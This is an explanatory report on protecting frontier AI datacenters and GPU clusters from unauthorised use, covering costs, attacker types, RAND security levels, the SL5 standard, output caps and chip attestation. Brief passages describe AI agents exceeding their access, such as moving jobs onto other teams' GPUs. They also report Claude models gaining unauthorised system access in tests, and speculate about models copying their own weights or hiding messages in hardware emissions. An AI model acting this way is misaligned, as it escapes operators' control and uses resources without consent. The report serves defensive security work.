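# Security of frontier AI datacenters and GPU clusters against unauthorised use

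## What an AI cluster is, and four kinds of unauthorised use

Frontier AI datacenters are sites where thousands of specialised chips train and run the most capable AI models. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel, though Google's TPUs and similar designs do the same job. Operators guard the models and data stored there, and they also have to control who runs work on the machines. Computing power is worth stealing because it is costly and often sold out. Governments also have an interest in it. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and the European Union sets safety duties for models trained with a great deal of computing power.

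Unauthorised use means running work on AI hardware without its owner's consent, beyond the permission given, or against the law that governs the hardware. The user may be a person, a company or an AI system.

### From the chip to the cluster

The smallest part of an AI cluster is a single GPU. Nvidia's H100, which has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, is no longer the newest model, but analysts still measure mixed stocks of chips in "H100-equivalents". A server usually holds eight H100s, which exchange data at very high speed over Nvidia's NVLink connections. The version of this server that Lambda, a cloud company, rents out also has 1.8 terabytes of ordinary memory and 26 terabytes of solid-state disk.

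A cluster joins many such servers through a fast internal network so that they can work on one job. In September 2026, Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 Cluster Demand Emerges* described a buyer seeking a fairly modest cluster of 16 servers, each with eight H200s (a later version of the H100 with 141 gigabytes of memory), to train a model with 300 billion parameters. Each server was to have eight network cards running at 400 gigabits a second, one per GPU. One such card carries 4,000 times as much data per second as a 100-megabit home connection, which largely explains why training has mostly stayed inside single buildings. The largest clusters are far bigger. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calculates that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage and networking.

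The GPUs also need shared storage, which holds the training data and the checkpoints (saved copies of a model partway through training). A scheduler takes in jobs, decides which GPUs will run them and starts them. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing*, the price list of a specialist GPU cloud, includes several kinds of storage and the two common schedulers, Slurm and Kubernetes, alongside the GPUs.

The management plane is the set of controllers, schedulers and firmware tools that operators use to run a cluster, separate from the jobs themselves. For instance, a small controller in each server lets an operator switch the power or reinstall the operating system remotely. Anyone who gains control of these tools can command many servers at once, so a break-in here is much worse than a break-in on one machine.

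The last layer is the tenants, the customers whose jobs run on the cluster. Most AI development happens on rented chips, according to Sastry and colleagues, so the owner of the hardware and its user are often different companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) finds that a cloud provider has billing records and basic technical data on how its hardware is running. These are probably enough to tell training from other work and to add up the computing a customer has used. To learn what data went into a model, the provider would have to look at the customer's own code and files.

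### Training, inference and what they cost

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that the model learns from data. Inference uses the finished model to produce outputs. Two formulas give the amount of computation each requires, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). Parameters are the individual weights, and tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

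- Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

The 2 comes from one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training does the same calculation, then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. The backward step takes about 4 more operations per parameter, which brings the total to 6. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and then only that fraction counts. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example from the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, in which training a model of 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5×10^22 FLOP, the same figure as 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion.

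A training run of 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the AI Act requires safety evaluations, would take 29 days on 10,000 H100s and almost eight years on 100. An H100 does about 4×10^14 useful operations a second in training, some 40% of its rated peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. At that rate, the run needs 2.5×10^10 GPU-seconds, or about 7 million GPU-hours. Another of the Commission's examples works out at 4.9×10^14 operations a second, so the rate used here is a little cautious.

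At the $4.50 per GPU-hour that Nebius charges, the run costs about $31 million. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reported a rise to that rate from $3.85 on 1 October 2026. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, found list prices from $1.99 to $12.29, which would put the same run between $14 million and $85 million. These totals exclude the experiments and failed attempts that come before a final run. The chips are also not always available. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists H100s without a long contract as sold out from February to April 2026.

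Running one copy of a model (inference) takes much less hardware than training it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run, and puts the weights of the leading open models (those that anyone may download) at around one terabyte. Thirteen H100s have enough memory to hold that, so two ordinary servers would be enough. Serving millions of users takes far more hardware, and most AI computing overall goes to inference.

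### Who uses the machines without permission

The four kinds of unauthorised use differ in which permission is missing, and each runs into a different defence first.

An intruder takes over machines directly, for example by finding a GPU server that accepts jobs from anyone on the internet and setting it to mine cryptocurrency. The usual aim is money, though an intruder could use the same access to run AI models or spy on the owner. The first defence is the network boundary: firewalls, password checks and up-to-date software. How strong these need to be depends on the attacker. RAND, an American research institute, grades protection by the attackers it is meant to stop, from SL1 (amateurs) to SL5 (the most capable states).

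A thief with a stolen account can get GPU time or model outputs at someone else's expense without breaking into a machine. For example, a programmer leaves a cloud password in public code, and a stranger uses it to run a chatbot on the programmer's account, a practice known as LLMjacking. Firewalls don't stop this because the requests look like normal ones from a paying customer. The first obstacle is a login that requires more than a password, and the next is a spending limit or an alert about an unusual bill.

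Employees and AI agents already have legitimate access to the cluster, and their use becomes unauthorised when they exceed it. For example, an engineer might queue a private project over the weekend to get free computing, or an AI agent told to speed up a test might move it onto GPUs reserved for another team. The agent may only be pursuing its assigned task by a route that nobody approved. The first defence against both is access rights and quotas, the rules in the scheduler and account system that determine who may start which jobs on which machines. If the operator has set these rules loosely, the cluster may lack this first defence against either kind of misuse.

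The remaining kind is use by customers or owners whom the law bars. For example, a company under export restrictions might rent H100s through a shell company abroad, probably to train and run models like any other AI developer. Because it pays its bills and logs in with its own credentials, none of the technical defences above would stop it. The first check it faces is administrative, either a provider's questions about who the customer is or an export licence. If the offender owns the hardware, for example after buying smuggled chips, there is no provider to ask questions, and only a government can object.

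Real cases will mix these. An intruder may begin with a stolen account, and a barred company could hire a thief.

### Stealing time and stealing weights

Theft of computing time resembles theft of electricity. While a GPU runs an intruder's job, it cannot run the owner's, but the owner regains that capacity when the theft ends. Sastry and colleagues note that an owner can easily expel hackers after detecting them.

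A thief who steals model weights copies them and leaves the original in place. Sending one terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. Expelling the intruder afterwards does not undo the theft, because further copies may exist anywhere. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem even when the developer cooperates, because ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights across many chips.

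A thief who steals a model's weights needs hardware to run them, and an attacker who hijacks GPUs needs a model to use them for AI. Someone who has both can run the model where its developer cannot filter or log its use or close an account. Only the owner of the hijacked machines can switch it off, and the owner may not know it is there. The model need not be stolen, since open weights are free to download. Barnett also considers future AI systems that might acquire servers and copy their own weights onto them without a human thief.

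### Why computing power looks governable

Governments find it hard to control data and algorithms, which can be copied almost for free once published. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that this makes computing power the best available means of controlling AI development. Their reasons are that computing power can be detected and measured, that access to it can be denied, and that few firms make the chips. Their argument concerns industrial-scale computing, and they would leave small-scale use unregulated. They concede that controls on computing will be less effective against small deployments of a model, especially when its weights are already in circulation.

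Large AI datacenters are detectable because of their size. They cover several football fields and need building permits and a large power supply, and one estimate cited by Sastry and colleagues counted only about 140 sites of the 100-megawatt class in 2023. But satellite images don't show what the computers inside are doing, and training may not always need one big site. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models a developer who keeps every site at or below 16 H100-equivalents, the size above which one proposed treaty would require registration. With 34 such sites on 100-megabit internet connections, the developer could reach 10^25 FLOP within two years, using hardware that costs about $31 million. This estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates from smaller published experiments. The resulting model would also be weaker than the total suggests,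 about as good as one from a well-balanced run of 6.4×10^24 FLOP at a single site. The exact price may be wrong, but the true cost would have to be much higher to put the scheme out of reach of a well-funded company.

Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can deny it to others, if necessary by unplugging it. This lets an owner shut out an intruder, but only after detecting the intrusion. Until then, the intruder can keep the owner from using the chip. Excludability also benefits whoever has the chip, even if they hold it illegally. A government cannot unplug a smuggled chip that it cannot find, and Barnett points out that smuggled chips lack the sales records that would normally help to trace them.

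Inspectors can count a cluster's chips, look up their speed and work out what the cluster could train. Some laws therefore set thresholds in computing power. The AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26. But the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling, by between 3-fold and 60-fold a year according to estimates Barnett cites. At those rates, what takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in somewhere between seven months and two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can also reduce the computing they need through distillation, which trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs, and fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further and typically needs less than 1% of the original computing. A model can also gain ability after training if its user lets it reason for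 longer or try many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that this sometimes takes as much computing as a small training run, yet current thresholds count only training. Barnett is less worried about this, since inference on a dangerous scale might itself require a cluster large enough for regulators to be watching.

The least disputed property is that few firms make the chips. Sastry and colleagues reported that Nvidia had over 90% of the market for datacenter GPU design, TSMC in Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, built the lithography machines that TSMC depends on. In 2026, Barnett still found the supply chain extremely concentrated. Other, less efficient manufacturing methods might one day reduce this concentration. A more immediate limit is that control over the factories covers only new chips. Barnett considers these much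 easier to track than the chips already sold, which are the ones an intruder can hijack today.

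## How a large AI datacenter is secured

A large AI datacenter has several layers of defence, and which ones an attacker faces depends on where the attack starts. A burglar starts at the fence and a remote hacker at a login page, while employees and AI agents start inside most of the layers. Most published guidance on these defences is about protecting model weights. The same locks and firewalls also keep outsiders from using the chips, but limiting outgoing data, one of the strongest protections for weights, does very little against unauthorised computing.

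### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) set out its scale from SL1 to SL5 in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Login with more than a password, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, guarded datacenters, outside security reviews |
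| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few routes to the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing (encryption that protects data while a chip is using it), four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Complete network isolation, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

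*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an operation by an SL5 attacker to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

To decide which measures each level needs, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of stealing weights, in nine categories. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in. RAND included a method if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented on the method thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that had never become public.

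RAND then asked experts to rate how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each score reflects the chance that a single operation could use the method successfully against an average technology company with SL1 defences. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, though most commented on only a minority of the methods. It showed them draft scores, held workshops to debate them, and settled on a rough average. RAND ignored expert claims that known cases contradicted. The security levels first require a defence against a method at the level corresponding to the weakest attacker who scores above 1. Eight methods scored 1 for criminals and insiders but higher for state groups, so a company that plans only for criminals can overlook them.

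These scores are expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more about ordinary hacking than about spies. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. It also did not cover sabotage or the misuse of legitimate access to a model. A facility's level therefore indicates how well it protects its weights, and only indirectly how well it protects its computing time.

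### Doors and staff

Guards, fences and locked doors stop strangers from touching the machines. A moment of contact can be enough for an attacker. For example, RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives someone full remote control of a device. From SL3 upwards, RAND adds frequent searches for intruders and hidden equipment. Thiergart and colleagues also want an entrance with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an authorised person.

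People have to enter a working datacenter often to replace broken hardware. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that hardware in the newest AI datacenters fails daily and sometimes hourly. Every repair visit is a chance to bring in something harmful. Controls on physical entry also don't stop remote intruders.

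Vetting screens the people authorised to enter the datacenter. RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2, a security level that includes no defence against them. Under the SL5 standard, every employee fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The company also interviews those with the most sensitive access and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months for the least sensitive posts and every 13 months for the most sensitive. A private company may consult only the records that the law opens to it. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and suspect that governments may have to help.

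A two-person rule limits the damage when vetting fails. A sensitive command takes effect only after two authorised people approve it, and the operator can enforce this by giving each approver part of a cryptographic key. In the most secure rooms of an SL5 site, two authorised people must also be present at all times. The rule fails if the two collude, so NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the duty. It could also fail if one attacker takes over both accounts.

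How far two-person approval protects computing time depends on which commands require it. Thiergart and colleagues emphasise commands that touch the most capable models or their encryption keys. An engineer might not need anyone's approval to run a private job on idle GPUs.

Guo and Tomlinson also count autonomous AI agents as insiders. No background check exists for an agent, so operators have to rely more on access rights and monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against spies to cover much of the risk from a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend), but the first version of their standard has no measures specific to that risk.

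### The outer network

Guo and Tomlinson divide the computing environment into four zones: access, computing, storage and management. Remote users connect to the access zone, where the operator checks their identity and permissions. If the datacenter offers AI models to customers, this zone also contains a gateway that counts the tokens they use and passes their requests to the right servers. Separate machines bring in training data from outside.

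This boundary keeps out strangers without credentials and can slow down anyone who sends too many requests, but it does not stop a stranger who has a customer's password. It can also fail because of outdated software, sometimes in an overlooked place. RAND gives the example of a breach at the password company LastPass, which began with a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier. Capable attackers also use zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

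A wrong setting can have the same effect as a flaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The models had reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. In these cases, the boundary failed to contain software that its operator had started deliberately.

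### The network between the GPUs

Once an intruder is past the outer boundary, ordinary security standards offer less help. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, compares widely used standards with the needs of a datacenter that trains frontier models. The standards include ISO 27001, SOC 2 and NIST's SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security measures. The paper finds that much of this material still applies, but that it was not written with AI training in mind.

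Ordinary security practice relies heavily on inspecting data as it enters or leaves the network or moves between its segments. In a training cluster, however, most data travels between GPUs, which must constantly combine their results. The buyer's 16-server cluster described earlier, small by frontier standards, would have 128 network cards with a combined capacity of 51 terabits a second, more than 5,000 times that of a 10-gigabit connection to the outside world. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the networks joining AI chips lack the inspection points that security standards depend on, and that normal monitoring may be infeasible at these speeds.

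An intruder on one server may be able to reach others without passing through a firewall or similar barrier. The usual defence is "zero trust", in which every user, device and job must prove its identity and permissions for each request, even inside the building. This limits what an intruder can do with one stolen password or captured server, but it doesn't help if the stolen account already has permission to use the whole cluster.

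In shared clusters, operators use virtual machines and containers, which are software partitions, to separate customers on the same hardware. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a malicious customer might break out of a partition and reach the underlying server. If the operator fails to clear a GPU's memory between jobs, the next customer may also be able to read data left by the last one. The Foundation for American Innovation analysed only datacenters with a single owner and a single user, so these risks add to the gaps it found.

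Some companies now train one model across several sites, which sends internal traffic outside the building. Microsoft uses its own fibre-optic cables for this traffic, according to Guo and Tomlinson. An attacker can still tap or interfere with a long cable, so Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in a row at each end. The two devices must come from different manufacturers so that a flaw in one would not expose the data.

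### The management plane

The small controller in each server, the baseboard management controller, can also change how the server starts up and install firmware, the software built into hardware components. It works independently of the server's operating system and has its own network. Keeping that network separate prevents ordinary customers from reaching the controller.

An attacker who gets in, perhaps through a leaked credential or an insecure remote interface, may be able to install malicious firmware. This runs beneath the operating system, where it can avoid many security programs, and it survives the usual remedies of reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk. Guo and Tomlinson rank malicious firmware among the most significant threats to AI datacenters. They point out that a customer who rents a whole server with direct access to its hardware may also be able to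 tamper with the firmware, which could leave the next customer with a compromised machine.

For someone who only wants computing power, the scheduler may be an even better target. Whoever controls it can start jobs on any GPU it manages, possibly under a real customer's name, without breaking into each server.

Ordinary standards cover administrators' tools, but the Foundation for American Innovation argues that the consequences are different in a training cluster, where one compromise can spread to all the machines. A training run also depends on all its servers at once, and Guo and Tomlinson note that the failure of a single node can halt a run that has been going for weeks. This makes operators reluctant to disconnect servers on suspicion alone. At the rental price of $4.50 per GPU-hour used earlier, stopping 10,000 H100s for a day to look for an intruder would waste more than $1 million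 of computing.

The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management plane as a "Tier-0" network, the most privileged class of system. This means isolating it, tightening access to the controllers, monitoring them where possible and vetting firmware suppliers. The Foundation would write these rules as a supplement to SP 800-53, so that companies don't have to start again with a new standard. In July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson still found no established standards written specifically for AI datacenters. Work is under way, though, and NIST (2026) included both the SL5 standard and a RAND standard for SL3 in the programme of a datacenter security workshop.

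### Checkpoints and the supply chain

Long training runs frequently save checkpoints, which include a copy of the model's weights, so that they can resume after a failure. These copies make the storage system a target for anyone who wants to steal the weights. RAND's SL2 calls for encrypting the weights and keeping the keys in a separate management system. At SL3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying the weights difficult.

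These measures fail when someone makes an extra copy and leaves it somewhere less secure. In *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said some developers' weights were still on researchers' own machines, including laptops. Tampering is another danger, because a run restarted from an altered checkpoint will continue training the altered model. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing standards do too little to protect checkpoints against either threat. It advises operators to guard checkpoint storage as closely as their most privileged systems.

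An attacker can bypass all these layers by tampering with equipment or software before it arrives. A hidden flaw in a chip or network card could give a foreign intelligence service access from the first day. Software is easier to tamper with. In December 2022, attackers got a malicious component into test versions of PyTorch, software many developers use to build models, by imitating one of the packages it relied on.

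Buyers can inspect hardware, test samples and use more than one supplier. Thiergart and colleagues propose checking, for example, that a sample of new AI chips rejects firmware without a valid signature. But so few companies make the key components that buyers have little power to demand changes and often no alternative supplier. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes that the US government map the supply chains of AI datacenters and discourage the purchase of components from China.

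### The SL5 standard of 2026

The SL5 standard is an attempt to turn RAND's highest security level into building plans and purchasing rules. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, published version 0.1 a year later as a supplement to SP 800-53. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, as did a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though the Task Force notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse the result. The standard is mainly meant for a lab that is close to automating AI research. Such a lab would get more and more of a model's value from using it internally, so it could accept cutting off public access.

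The design of the SL5 network is based on an air gap, meaning that the network has no connection to any outside network. It may extend to other secure sites over encrypted links, so a researcher in a San Francisco office could work on it if the office meets the same standard. Training data and software have to come in through a separate staging area, where automated systems scan for malicious content and people review what the systems flag. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no known method can reliably detect malicious content planted by a sophisticated attacker.

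Inside this network are smaller isolated areas, the weight enclaves. Only machines in an enclave may handle the weights of the most sensitive models. The rules for enclaves are much stricter than for the rest of the network:

- **Signed code only.** A program runs only if it has passed testing and carries a valid cryptographic signature. Nobody can type in code and run it on the spot.
- **One building.** An enclave cannot extend across sites or connect directly to another enclave. Larger transfers travel on encrypted disks, which could make it impractical to train one model in several places.
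- **A physical limit on outgoing data.** Hardware caps how fast data can leave, even if an intruder controls the software.
- **Shielding.** Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that a spy can use to reconstruct data. The cabinets holding enclave machines must weaken these signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The surrounding rooms have shielding of their own and generally no windows.

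The shielding is partly a precaution against AI. Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility that an advanced model could send hidden messages by varying its own hardware's emissions.

The signed-code rule does the most to prevent unauthorised computing, because an intruder who reaches an enclave cannot simply upload a mining program or an open-weight model and run it. However, the rule does not cover the whole facility. Researchers need to try things quickly, so the wider SL5 network allows code that has not gone through the full human review, including experiments that AI models write and run themselves. This code runs in confined environments with limited privileges, but an employee or agent who wanted to take computing time would probably find it easier there than in an enclave.

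Labs would have to begin years before they need this protection. Continuous shielding is hard to add to a finished building. A chipmaker must include security features before it sends a design to the factory, so a customer who asks for them afterwards has to wait for a later generation of chips. Building a vetted workforce also takes time. The Task Force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, which leaves little or no time between the two dates.

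In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether even two encryption devices can protect a long-distance link against a state. They let a company's own security chief certify its buildings, but ask whether that provides much assurance compared with a government inspection.

### Why slowing the exit protects weights but not chips

Limits on outgoing data work because frontier models are large and their answers are small. The time needed to steal a model is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. Stealing a one-terabyte model, which is 8 trillion bits, takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second but about 93 days at 1 megabit a second, which gives defenders far longer to notice.

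Text needs much less capacity. RAND estimates that three words make about four tokens. If a word and the space after it average six characters, a token is 4.5 bytes, and a 1-megabit-per-second connection can carry about 28,000 tokens a second. That could be plenty for a lab's internal use. A public service that produces a million tokens a second would need 36 megabits per second, and a thief using that whole connection could remove a terabyte in about two and a half days.

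Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, suggests capping the total amount of data that leaves the servers, as well as the speed at which it leaves. If a model's useful output over its lifetime is smaller than its weights, the operator could set the cap too low for the weights to get out. A busy public service would exceed such a cap, but Greenblatt points out that a thief would still have to take over a large share of its outgoing traffic, which is hard to do unnoticed. Thiergart and colleagues also assume, for their limit, that the weights are much larger than the output. They suggest reducing the output further, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave.

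RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to normal work. They may have disagreed partly because uses vary, since a limit that suits an internal research model could severely disrupt a popular chatbot. Network limits also don't stop someone from walking out with a disk.

The cap on outgoing data barely hinders someone who only wants to use the chips, because the computing happens on site and only the result has to leave. A million tokens of text amount to 4.5 megabytes, which pass through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in 36 seconds. Cryptocurrency mining sends out even less data relative to the computing it uses. The cap doesn't apply to incoming data, so it would not prevent intruders from bringing in their own model if they couldn't use the one already there. An intruder who trained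 a large new model on the chips would face the cap only when trying to copy the model out. To stop the computing itself, an operator needs controls on which programs may start and who may start them.

### RAND's datacenter for inference only

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a more specialised facility that would only run finished models, at SL5. The design divides the system into strictly separate partitions, so that an attacker who takes over one does not automatically control the rest. Between the partitions are data diodes, devices that physically limit data to one direction. Where partitions have to exchange information, they use formally verified protocols, whose rules engineers have mathematically proved to meet their specification.

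Such proofs are practical only for simple systems, so RAND removes every feature the facility can do without. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides by a RAND researcher and a security engineer, describes a heavily stripped-down design with fixed software, custom equipment, no ordinary networking, few people on site and tight limits on what anyone may bring in. Users must accept delays and interruptions. Comer and Young concluded that adding more controls to a general-purpose datacenter would bring only limited gains.

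This approach also makes the chips much less useful to a thief. If the equipment can run only one fixed program, an intruder cannot switch it to mining or training, although an authorised user could still submit work for an unapproved purpose. The owner can't easily repurpose the equipment either, so a lab that constantly changes its models and code would find the design very restrictive. RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

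RAND believes such a facility could be built now with proven technology, two years after it judged SL5 impossible. The two judgements are compatible because the 2024 one concerned companies that train models, do research on them and serve the public over the internet. The new design avoids most of the difficulty by giving up nearly all of those activities.

### What the leading labs have in place

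Anthropic's public documents suggest its defences are around SL3. In May 2025, Anthropic reported on its ASL-3 safeguards, the protections it requires for models above a certain level of danger. The security measures included limits on outgoing bandwidth, two-person authorisation and control over the software on employees' computers. They were meant to protect weights against attackers other than states, which is roughly RAND's definition of SL3. But SL3 also covers insiders, and that same month Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the attackers its standard had to stop.

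Anthropic has since raised its aims. When it presented the third version of its safety policy in 2026, it said that ASL-3 had proved feasible overall. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new policy requires protection against insiders and recommends SL4 for the industry, with safeguards that would apply even to a chief executive. Anthropic will also publish plans for improving its security, but it describes their goals as "not hard commitments".

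Anthropic directs some of its monitoring at its own AI. In its February 2026 risk report, it lists checks on proposed changes to its software and automatic monitoring of how its staff use Claude Code, its programming agent. In the next report, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the security blog rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

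There is less evidence about the industry as a whole. In a later study of how to protect research secrets, RAND wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower levels. The Foundation for American Innovation found that, above that baseline, labs and datacenter operators either treat their AI clusters like ordinary datacenters or devise their own rules. This makes it hard for outsiders to compare companies' security.

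## Security features inside the chips

Modern AI chips have built-in security features that can keep working when an attacker controls the server around them. These features let a remote computer check which firmware a GPU is running, a customer hide a job from the machine's operator, and an operator divide one GPU among several customers. Chipmakers built them mainly so that companies could run private work on rented machines. They are only partly useful for keeping unwanted jobs off the chips.

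### From power-on to a signed report

Nvidia publishes only an outline of how its security hardware works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out many of the details for the H100. They recorded the exchanges between the GPU and its driver, the software through which the operating system controls it, and compared them with Nvidia's patents. An H100 starts up and proves its identity in five steps:

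1. During manufacturing, the chip receives a unique secret key in its fuses, tiny circuits whose settings are permanent. Nvidia issues a certificate for this key. The key is the root of trust, the fixed point on which every later check depends.
2. When the power comes on, a small security processor starts from permanent code inside the chip. It runs the next piece of firmware only if that firmware carries a valid Nvidia signature. The new firmware then checks the piece after it in the same way. This is secure boot.
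3. The GPU also calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of its firmware and settings. This is measured boot. It mixes some of these fingerprints with its built-in secret to produce another key, the attestation key, so altered firmware would produce a different one.
4. When a checking program asks for proof, the GPU sends a report with 64 records of its firmware and settings, signed with the attestation key.
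5. The checker follows the chain of certificates from the GPU up to Nvidia and asks an Nvidia service whether any of them has lost its validity. It then compares the fingerprints with a list of approved values. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

The checker may run on the same machine or elsewhere. Intel offers a remote service that verifies the evidence from an Intel processor and forwards the GPU's evidence to a similar service at Nvidia.

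A failed check doesn't always mean an attack. Nvidia has warned that some GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, can fail the check after a harmless repair that permanently switches off a faulty part of their memory. An operator who automatically shut out every GPU that failed the check would lose some good ones.

### What attestation can refuse

Attestation blocks a job only when the job needs something that is withheld from machines that fail the check. For example, a developer can encrypt a model's weights and release the key only to machines that pass. An operator can also keep a server out of the cluster until its firmware matches the approved values, which helps against a customer who tampers with a rented machine.

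The GPU's report covers its firmware and settings, but not the customer's program. To check the program, the checker also needs a report from the server's main processor (CPU). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the CPU's report as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. An operator can therefore approve one complete software package and refuse all others. But if the approved package lets users run their own code, as a research system normally must, somebody can start a mining program after the check without changing the launch measurement. Attestation works best when the machine has only one fixed job, as in RAND's design for an inference-only datacenter.

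Attestation also doesn't establish who is using the machine, so anyone with a valid or stolen account can still start the approved software. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that the evidence doesn't reveal where the machine is either. Locating a chip therefore requires other methods, such as timing its replies.

### Hiding a job from its host

In an ordinary cloud, whoever controls the host software can read a customer's data while the job is running. Confidential computing prevents this by running the job in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the host never holds. Nvidia extends this protection to the GPU, but its system needs a CPU with a matching feature, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV.

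On an H100, the CPU and GPU encrypt the data they send each other. Inside the GPU, the data sits unencrypted in a protected region of memory, and a hardware firewall blocks the host from reading it. When Gu and colleagues scanned the GPU's control registers from the host, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 did not. They could not tell whether these were dangerous, because Nvidia keeps the specifications secret. They also found that some information about commands crossed the link unencrypted. A hostile host might use it to infer what a job was doing, or to repeat or reorder some commands.

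The protection barely slows the GPU's calculations, but it does slow data transfers. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested a B300, a GPU from the newer Blackwell generation. Matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI models, ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. When the GPU served a language model, it produced 13% to 27% less output, because every transfer between CPU and GPU carries a fixed delay. Changing one software setting recovered 57% of the loss in one test. Yin and Wang work at Phala, which makes software for confidential computing, and most of their B300 figures come from single runs.

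Confidential computing protects weights and data from an intruder who has taken over the host, but it does not protect computing time. Gu and colleagues note that anyone who controls the host can still shut the job down, and an intruder could do this to free the GPU for other work. The owner can also shut down a hijacker's job but has to notice it first, and confidential computing can make that harder. If someone uses a stolen account to start a confidential virtual machine, its encryption hides the program from the cloud provider, which can see only outward signs such as the bill and the power the machine draws.

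### Dividing one GPU among tenants

A small job may need only part of a GPU, so operators often share one among several tenants. They can let the tenants take turns, or use Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) to give each one a separate slice of the chip's processors and memory. MIG's isolation prevents one form of unauthorised use, because a tenant who has paid for one slice cannot take over the others, but it does not limit what tenants run in their own slices.

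The slices are not completely separate. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, tested MIG on the GH200, which combines a Hopper GPU with an Nvidia CPU. They found that the slices share the counters that track memory use and the driver that responds to them. By measuring small delays, a tenant without special privileges could identify a neighbour's workload, including which language model it was running, with about 90% accuracy. The tenant could also estimate the length of a prompt to within about five tokens on average.

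Two cooperating programs in different slices could exchange hidden messages at about 8,500 bits a second. They would need 0.03 seconds to leak a 256-bit encryption key and about 30 years to leak a one-terabyte model. Nvidia told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it does not consider the leak a security issue, because the information is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink connections. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink.

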